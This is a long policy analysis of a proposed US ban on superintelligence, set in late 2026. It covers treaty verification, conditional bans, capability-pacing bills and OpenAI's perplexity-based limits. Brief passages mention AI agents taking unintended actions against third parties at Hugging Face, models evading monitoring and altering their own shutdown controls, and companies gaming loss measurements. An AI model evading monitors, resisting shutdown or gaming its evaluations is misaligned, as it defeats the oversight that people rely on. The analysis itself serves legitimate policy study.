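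In his summary, Khanna also asks the administration for enforceable agreements and for targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI, according to Stan. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, has taken a particular interest in these talks. In September he called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest goal than a worldwide ban. Stan also reports that Khanna has sent letters to Chinese AI laboratories. He can't make them answer, but a useful reply would be evidence of whether Chinese developers would accept limits.

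Congress can tell a department to seek an agreement, but it can't make the president sign one, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. Requiring a department to negotiate, as the sponsors propose, would therefore achieve little under a president who didn't want a deal. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The timing of the Sanders–Casar bill is also awkward. It would stop US companies at once, perhaps years before the new department that is supposed to help negotiate had any staff. The sponsors could fix this by having the State Department negotiate alone until the new department was ready.

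Export controls may help or hurt the negotiations. They slow China down and give the United States something to offer in return for an agreement. But Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, and each chip China makes for itself reduces American leverage. So far the controls haven't prevented talks. The United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two leaders still agreed on guardrails.

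### Should a treaty come first?

Some of the people the bill would regulate say they would slow down if other countries did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. The press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes both statements. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

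Casar acknowledged that day that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. This is a good answer to companies that want to make their own rules, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who would accept binding safety rules yet fear that a pause would help China.

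A better reply is that no country will stop if each waits for the others. The United States also has the strongest AI companies, so China has little reason to believe that Washington wants limits until it imposes some on itself. A domestic law would create the inspectors and definitions needed for a treaty.

The history of protecting the ozone layer gives this reply some support. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. The main international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987. But giving up advanced AI would be a far greater sacrifice, because companies could replace CFCs in spray cans cheaply and no country expected to gain a military advantage by keeping them.

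The Montreal Protocol is also a model for a compromise. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals, had ratified it. Congress could likewise pass a pause now that would begin when China adopted an equivalent one. This would remove most of the competition objection, but it would let China decide when American companies had to stop. The sponsors would presumably reject that condition, since they think American companies are already dangerous.

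### The British bill

Allied countries matter because a US ban would give companies a reason to move research abroad. Britain would be an obvious destination for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although the Sanders–Casar ban on funding might stop its American parent company from paying for forbidden work there.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on September 8 that a British bill would also ban superintelligent AI. To become law, the bill would have to pass the House of Commons and the House of Lords and receive royal assent. The government controls most of the debating time in the Commons, so bills rarely pass without ministers' support.

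If both bans passed, they would cover the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies would find it harder to escape the rules by moving, and the two governments would have a common position to take to China. But the two laws would need similar definitions, or companies would move the work to whichever country defined it more narrowly.

### How inspectors would check a treaty

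Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a complete example treaty meant to solve this problem. Under the treaty, the two countries would lead a coalition that limited training compute and tracked AI chips. Unlike the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, the agreement would last only until developers could build superintelligence safely.

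The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The largest group exempt from this rule, 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach the training limit at the speed used earlier for H100s.

Inspectors would start with the supply of new chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A treaty body could register each chip as it left the factory and then check where it went.

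One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key that only it should hold. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers round trip and the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, it couldn't answer a server near Singapore that quickly. But someone who extracted the key could have another device in Singapore answer for the chip.

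Chips already in use are harder to find. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would fill 14 clusters, each able to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month. Inspectors would also have to rely on China for records of the chips it makes itself.

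A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, so inspectors would need to enter data centers. They could use the sampling method that Shavit proposed for a single country's companies, but a government that wanted to cheat would be harder to catch than a company, because it would control the guards and the power supply and could refuse entry on grounds of national security. Even an honest government would worry that inspectors might steal its companies' models.

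In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organization RAND, identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six to be confident of escaping detection. But most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent, so if Trump and Xi agreed on a ban in December, they couldn't verify it properly for some time.

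Arms control has worked best with large objects. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years and checked what left it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program after signing it. Data centers resemble the missile factory, but the research that makes AI more capable is closer to biological weapons work, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

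Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. The treaty's limit, like the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, would therefore have to keep falling until monitoring covered many ordinary computers. For this reason, the example treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. No sensor can detect such research, so inspectors would depend on interviews, spies and whistleblowers. A Chinese scientist who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face prosecution for espionage, so the treaty would need a promise of immunity from Beijing that scientists believed.

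## Proposals to set limits without a permanent ban

The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence is permanent, and their summary includes no condition for lifting it. Other proposals would stop or slow development of the most capable AI until somebody shows that people can control it, much as Khanna's bill would do for self-improving models. The data center moratorium that Sanders announced with Ocasio-Cortez also has an end condition: it would last until Congress passed an AI safety law.

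### The 2025 statement and Aguirre's wording

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported that in the organizers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

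The conditions would be hard to apply as law, because a bill needs more detail than a public appeal. The statement requires agreement among scientists that companies will build superintelligence safely, but scientists might think that a careful company could do so and still doubt that the actual companies will. It also doesn't specify who would count the scientists, or whether an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress would measure public support.

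Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has suggested wording closer to that of a law. Developers would have to prove to an independent authority that they had adequate control before they could build more capable systems. The authority's ruling would replace the consensus of a whole field. But because the test is control alone, the authority could approve a superintelligence that most voters didn't want.

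Gary Marcus prefers Aguirre's version to a permanent ban. His support for a temporary pause implies that ignorance is the reason to stop, and if so, it makes sense for the law to include a way to lift the ban when people know more. Aguirre's condition does less to address Marcus's objection to the United States acting alone, since China might continue while American developers were still trying to satisfy the authority.

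### The case for permanence

Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban, so the practical difference between the Sanders–Casar ban and Aguirre's rule is how many people would have to agree before a company could build a superintelligence. Repealing the ban would take a majority of the House, usually 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature. Under Aguirre's rule, a group of officials could allow a superintelligence without a new law.

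Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that officials will eventually make a mistake. If the authority considers one application a year and has a 2% chance each time of approving a system that nobody can control, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 years is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. The authority can reverse a wrongful refusal the next year, but it may not be able to undo the approval of a dangerous system.

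A condition for lifting a ban also gives companies something to lobby for. A company that expects permission will keep its researchers and data centers ready, and the longer it waits, the more money it has at stake. A permanent ban would encourage investors to put their money elsewhere.

But a condition can also give companies a commercial reason to research control, if they can sell a more capable system only after proving they can control it. Under a permanent ban, that proof would earn them nothing unless Congress changed the law.

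The risk of a mistaken approval is the better argument for a permanent ban, though it may only justify a very demanding test. If the authority could cut its chance of a mistake to 0.1% per application, the risk over 20 years would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows whether it could, because nobody has tested a superintelligence. A test of whether the system can be controlled would also not address Sanders's other objection, that a few very rich people would own it, though the 2025 statement at least gives the public a say in that.

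### Limiting the pace

Congress could also leave superintelligence legal and slow the companies' progress toward it. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

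The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The first precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill already tackles self-improvement directly, and more bluntly, though they call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to do so.

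Suppose CAISI allowed each developer to gain ten points a year on some index of capabilities. A company whose best model scored 160 would have to wait four years to reach 200, even if AI-assisted research could have got it there in two. That would give the rest of society more time to prepare. But unless CAISI tightened the limit, the company would be allowed to reach 200 after four years whether or not anyone had learned to control such a model.

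A uniform rate would also protect the leading company, since a rival that started 30 points behind could never catch up. CAISI could avoid this by limiting only models near the frontier. Limiting inputs, such as training compute, would be easier, but capabilities would still grow as methods improved. Under the draft, CAISI would have companies "specify" their bounds as well as keep to them, so CAISI would need the power to reject a bound that was too generous.

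The rest of the bill would give CAISI some means of checking. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violators would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

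The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day and the president signed it at once, those measures would not start until July 2028. Benjamin Todd roughly extrapolates that Claude would be close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, about six months earlier.

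Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but a company could still sell a superintelligence that the government had no reason to block. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

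### OpenAI's rising ceiling

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

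OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The emphasis has changed since 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence, and that even a global surveillance regime might fail.

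OpenAI's reason for a ceiling is close to the sponsors' reason for a ban. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Anyone who believes this should doubt that a safety test could justify a system far smarter than people. OpenAI and Sanders disagree mostly about systems that are only somewhat smarter.

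As Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. AI companies could reduce this risk by adopting limits individually, but an exemption from Congress would be safer.

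### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist had suggested this a week earlier, along with OpenAI's own scores (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text that was not in its training data. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over *N* tokens:

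perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose the text is "The court rejected the appeal" and the model has already read the first word.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| court | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| rejected | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| appeal | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 5.55, so the average is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

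A developer can measure loss throughout a training run and stop before it crosses a limit. It can also forecast the final loss, because Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers can't measure or forecast in this way whether a model will meet the Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence. A perplexity limit also avoids the main problem with a compute threshold, since a more efficient training method lets a company reach the limit sooner but not pass it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee making a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

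It is much less clear how perplexity could measure how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. AI therefore passed people on this measure years ago, while it was still worse than them at most other things. Somebody would have to work out which abilities correspond to each level of perplexity, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted this for the models OpenAI has already built.

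Mowshowitz explains that companies also can't yet compare their scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might both give a long word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, its perplexity on that word is 2, while a model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but differences in their training data would still affect the scores.

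### Kaplan's objections

On December 4 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he sees three problems with using loss to set the limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026).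 A Chinese blog post, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), gives the losses as about 0.90 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. A minimum loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on those scores set just above GPT-4's would not have prevented most of the progress in that period.

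Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse but barely harms its abilities. For example, a company might train the model without the kind of text that the test uses.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of exercises for this kind of training and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore make another break-in more likely.

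These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan would add a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. All three are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure than loss. A model that is good at evading monitoring might evade the test too, and METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely.

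### Who decides, and on what evidence?

The table compares how each design would let developers go further.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence required | If the evidence never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Congress, by repealing the law | None specified | The ban continues |
| 2025 statement | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | The prohibition continues |
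| Aguirre's wording | An independent authority | Proof of adequate control | Developers can't build more capable systems |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Government tests and safety standards | Development continues within any limits CAISI has set |
| OpenAI's proposal | Unclear | Proof of safeguards, starting with monitoring | Companies stop at the current limit, if they keep their word |

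If nobody ever shows that people can control a superintelligence, nobody may build one under the permanent ban, the 2025 statement or Aguirre's wording. A permanent ban differs from a conditional one only if someone produces that evidence, or if the authority accepts evidence that turns out to be wrong. For supporters of a permanent ban who are certain that control is impossible, the only risk of a conditional ban is therefore that the authority accepts mistaken evidence.

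The SAFE AI Act would leave development legal unless the government intervened, so a company without evidence that it could control a superintelligence could still train one. To stop it, CAISI would have to act on its suspicions, perhaps against a president who wanted the company to continue. OpenAI's plan would stop every company that lacked evidence, but only while all of them kept their promises, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause within three years of making it.

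## Who supports the bans and whether they can pass

According to Axios, no leading US politician had proposed banning superintelligence outright before Sanders announced his bill in September. Many more people want some kind of ban or stricter regulation than have endorsed his bill. The table sorts the main positions by what each person or group has publicly backed.

| Position | People and groups |
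|---|---|
| Back the Sanders–Casar bill | Sanders, Casar and some employees of AI companies |
| Want a ban on superintelligence, permanent or conditional | Ansari and the signers of the 2025 statement |
| Want a ban on self-improving AI | Khanna and Casar |
| Want regulation or a slower pace, but have not backed the bill | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Gary Marcus and Brendan Steinhauser |
| Oppose the bill | ITIF and Reason |

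### Who has endorsed the bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named no supporters besides the two sponsors in its September 3 announcement. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, a number of experts and current employees of AI companies had signed on in support, Cappelletti reported. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Another, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

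Scholz stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. He also called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than endorsing the bill's permanent ban. Someone with that view might be just as happy with a ban that ended once people knew how to control superintelligence.

These endorsements carry some weight because the signers work in the industry and could lose their jobs under a ban. But the companies employ thousands of people, and those who sign a public statement are unlikely to be typical. Others may agree but keep quiet. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Nothing connects the firings to the bill, but they may discourage other employees from speaking out.

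In Congress, Representative Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, the bill's two main policies. Supporting those policies is easier than supporting a bill text that includes 20-year prison sentences. Wilkins named Representative Ocasio-Cortez as one of the people pushing the bill, but her clearest commitment is to a different bill, the data center moratorium she announced with Sanders.

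Lawmakers usually endorse a bill by cosponsoring it. When Sanders and Casar reintroduce the current bill, its cosponsors will have to sign on again, and any who think the first version went too far can quietly decline. The new list of cosponsors will therefore be a better guide to the bill's support in the new Congress than anything lawmakers signed before the election.

### Borrowed endorsements

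Khanna consulted METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research about his bill, but this does not mean they endorse it. He has not published the bill, so none of them can endorse its wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it would probably welcome some form of ban. METR has more reason to avoid taking sides, since companies give it access partly because they expect it to be impartial.

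Some famous people who seem to support the Sanders–Casar bill have only endorsed a similar proposal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. That prohibition is conditional, so signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to a permanent ban.

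There is no good evidence that Hinton, Bengio or Bannon has endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The data center moratorium bill cites warnings from Hinton and Bengio, but a bill can quote people without their support. Cappelletti reported that Bannon and Sanders both attended a conference on AI in September, but Bannon's attendance shows only that he is worried about AI, which he had already made clear.

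### Opponents and the undecided

The clearest opponents are ITIF, which thinks the bill would sacrifice AI's benefits and help China, and the libertarian magazine Reason, which thinks it would outlaw systems already in use. Reason also mocks the idea that saving humanity "naturally" requires a new Cabinet department, and many Republicans would share that objection.

Some on the left are skeptical too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why lawmakers are panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because the companies are spending money so fast, and that safety may be a pretext. If enough progressives saw a pause as a favor to the companies, Casar could lose votes in his own caucus.

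Brendan Steinhauser, a longtime Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. His reaction is discouraging for the sponsors, because conservatives who already worry about superintelligence should be among the easiest Republicans to persuade.

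The frontier developers want something milder than a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slowing the growth of models' capabilities (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). OpenAI wants shared limits that rise over time, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if everyone else paused too. These positions help the sponsors argue that the danger is real, but the companies will probably lobby against a law that might make their best models illegal.

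Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump has "very little understanding" of the issue and worries mainly about the economic effects of a slowdown.

His administration does oversee AI companies, though. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement in Senator Schiff's bill would "in effect" write the administration's current approach into law. Trump may therefore object less to controls on AI in general than to controls set by Congress, which he couldn't relax.

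### What the polls show

The most relevant poll, now more than a year old, is the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept a safe superintelligence, so it doesn't show which group is larger. The institute had an interest in the result because it was about to publish its statement calling for a prohibition.

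In a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, YouGov asked 1,118 Americans more directly about superintelligence, and 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent it.

Support for a pause depends on how pollsters ask about it. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% would support a pause on some large-scale AI research, while 25% would oppose one. YouGov's polls that month found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap. Random error in samples this large is only about two or three percentage points, so the wording may affect the results more than who was sampled.

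Support could be higher now, since all these polls came before last summer's break-ins. But none included questions about prison sentences, a new department, or what would happen if China carried on. Mentioning China would probably lower measured support, and starting with the Hugging Face incident would probably raise it. To be fair, a pollster asking about the Sanders–Casar bill would need to describe both its permanent ban and its pause, then ask whether people would still support the bill if other countries didn't follow.

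General worry about AI is poor evidence of support for a ban. In a recent poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Cappelletti mentions this poll in his report on the Sanders–Casar bill, but people who dislike data centers' noise and water use may have no opinion about superintelligence. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might prefer a tax on AI companies to a ban on self-improvement.

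Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, conclude from the midterms that "voters hate unchecked AI", but add that people weren't voting on AI alone. A candidate who won while promising to lower electricity bills has no mandate to imprison AI executives. Voters' dislike of unchecked AI gives lawmakers a reason to act, but they could do so by passing nearly any of the rival proposals instead of the ban.

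### The votes in Congress

The Associated Press reported on December 4, 2026, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, that Democrats argue the rapid growth of AI demands action. The week before, several top Democrats had demanded new restrictions in response to reports of safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). A ban would still have to get through the House, the Senate and the White House.

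The House is the easiest of the three. A bill needs 218 votes if every member votes, and the majority party controls which bills reach the floor. Casar will lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus again and meet weekly with the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, according to *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026). The caucus has just over 100 members. Even if they all supported the ban, which is unlikely, Casar would need about as many more votes from outside it.

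Many of those votes would have to come from moderates. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI because the Democrats who won are so varied, including Adam Hamilton, a moderate from Kansas. The party was already divided in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In March Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" because China would move faster. He would have at least as much reason to object to a two-year pause on advanced AI.

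In the Senate, it usually takes 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Democrats and the independents who vote with them went into the election with 47 seats. Because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties, they needed 51 for a majority, a gain of four. To reach 60 they would have needed to gain 13, which no party had done in a single election since 1958. Even a party with 60 seats would need a vote from the other party if one of its own moderates opposed the bill. If Democrats had 54 seats and four of their senators opposed a ban, the ban would need ten Republican votes.

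The budget reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass some bills with a simple majority, but it is meant for taxes and spending. Senators can strike out a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a criminal ban on superintelligence would be easy to remove on those grounds. Casar's proposed tax on AI could have a better chance of passing this way than any of the bans.

Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule, but they would still face Trump's veto. Overriding it would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would have had to gain 20 Senate seats to reach 67 on their own.

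Control of the committees will help the sponsors get attention. Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a series of contentious hearings this week. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labor, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. But his bill would probably go mainly to other committees, since the Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee.

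Senate Democrats are also debating whether to set up a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A select committee could spare a broad bill from going through a dozen ordinary committees, but only if the Senate gave it the power to approve legislation. Many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations, and a committee of that kind could delay a bill while it wrote its report.

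The ban would also have to compete with other bills for Congress's time. Hashim and colleagues count three "serious" bills on frontier AI, and the Sanders–Casar bill is not among them. If Congress passes one of the three first, many members will feel they have dealt with the problem. The sponsors could try to add a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) to whichever bill is advancing, which would be much easier with a one-page text than with a plan for a new department.

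### Could a narrow bill win Republican votes?

Casar said a narrow bill against recursive self-improvement was one "we could maybe even get Republican support on". The bill would leave out the new department and the general pause, so a Republican could vote for it without enlarging the government much or stopping ordinary AI development. It would also be easier to explain to voters, because its message is simply that "people should stay in charge of AI".

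Several Republicans have already supported measures on advanced AI:

| Republican | What they have backed |
|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley | Mandatory testing of advanced systems |
| Sen. Marsha Blackburn | The same testing bill, and licensing in a bill of her own |
| Sen. Jim Banks | Attention to self-improvement in voluntary tests |
| Rep. Pat Harrigan | Tracking how good AI gets at AI research |
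| Rep. Celeste Maloy | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Rep. Brett Guthrie | A kill switch for models that "go rogue" |
| Rep. Mike Lawler | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents |

None of these measures is a ban on RSI, but the draft Maloy released with two Democrats would let a federal office in effect ban fully automated AI research. That makes her the best evidence for Casar's hope. Banks and Harrigan have shown interest in self-improvement specifically, though so far they only want the government to monitor it.

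Hawley told Raw Story (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026) that "there needs to be legislation on this". Blackburn cosponsored his testing bill in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she sits on the committee handling the bill and chairs a subcommittee, but industry opposition might still stop it. If a Republican bill that only requires testing can't get out of a Republican committee, then Republican interest in AI safety doesn't easily turn into votes.

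Guthrie's support for a kill switch may matter more, because he chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January and is not known as a critic of the industry. A kill-switch requirement would overlap with Khanna's ban on models that alter their own shutdown controls. Khanna's clause might attract more Republicans than the ban on self-improvement, since hardly anyone will publicly defend an AI that can't be switched off.

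The narrow bill does not address Republicans' fear of China, and may make it worse. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, automated research could be what keeps American companies ahead, and senators who want to beat China will be reluctant to ban the fastest way to make progress.

The bill's chances therefore depend heavily on which version Casar writes. If he reuses the first precursor trait from the Sanders–Casar bill, he could outlaw every leading model, and Republicans would have the same reasons to vote against it as before. A ban only on self-improvement without human involvement would be more likely to pass, but it would also change less, because companies could go on using AI in research much as they do now. Anthropic might find it awkward to oppose such a ban, since its chief science officer already says that the industry must avoid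 unsupervised RSI. Trump would also have less to object to if Sanders is right that he mainly fears a slowdown.

Casar's best opportunity may be to add a short AI provision to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. When Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. Lawmakers supported that bill for its military pay and weapons programs, though, and the leaders who negotiate the final text usually drop anything that might lose votes, so a provision on recursive self-improvement would need support from both parties to survive.

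A narrow ban with a generous rule on human approval could plausibly become law in the next two years, but probably won't. The Sanders–Casar bill is much less likely to pass while Trump is president. Its sponsors are also thinking about the next election, and progressives see the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates, Wu reported. So far, those candidates have pursued AI measures other than a ban. In September, Cappelletti noted, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.
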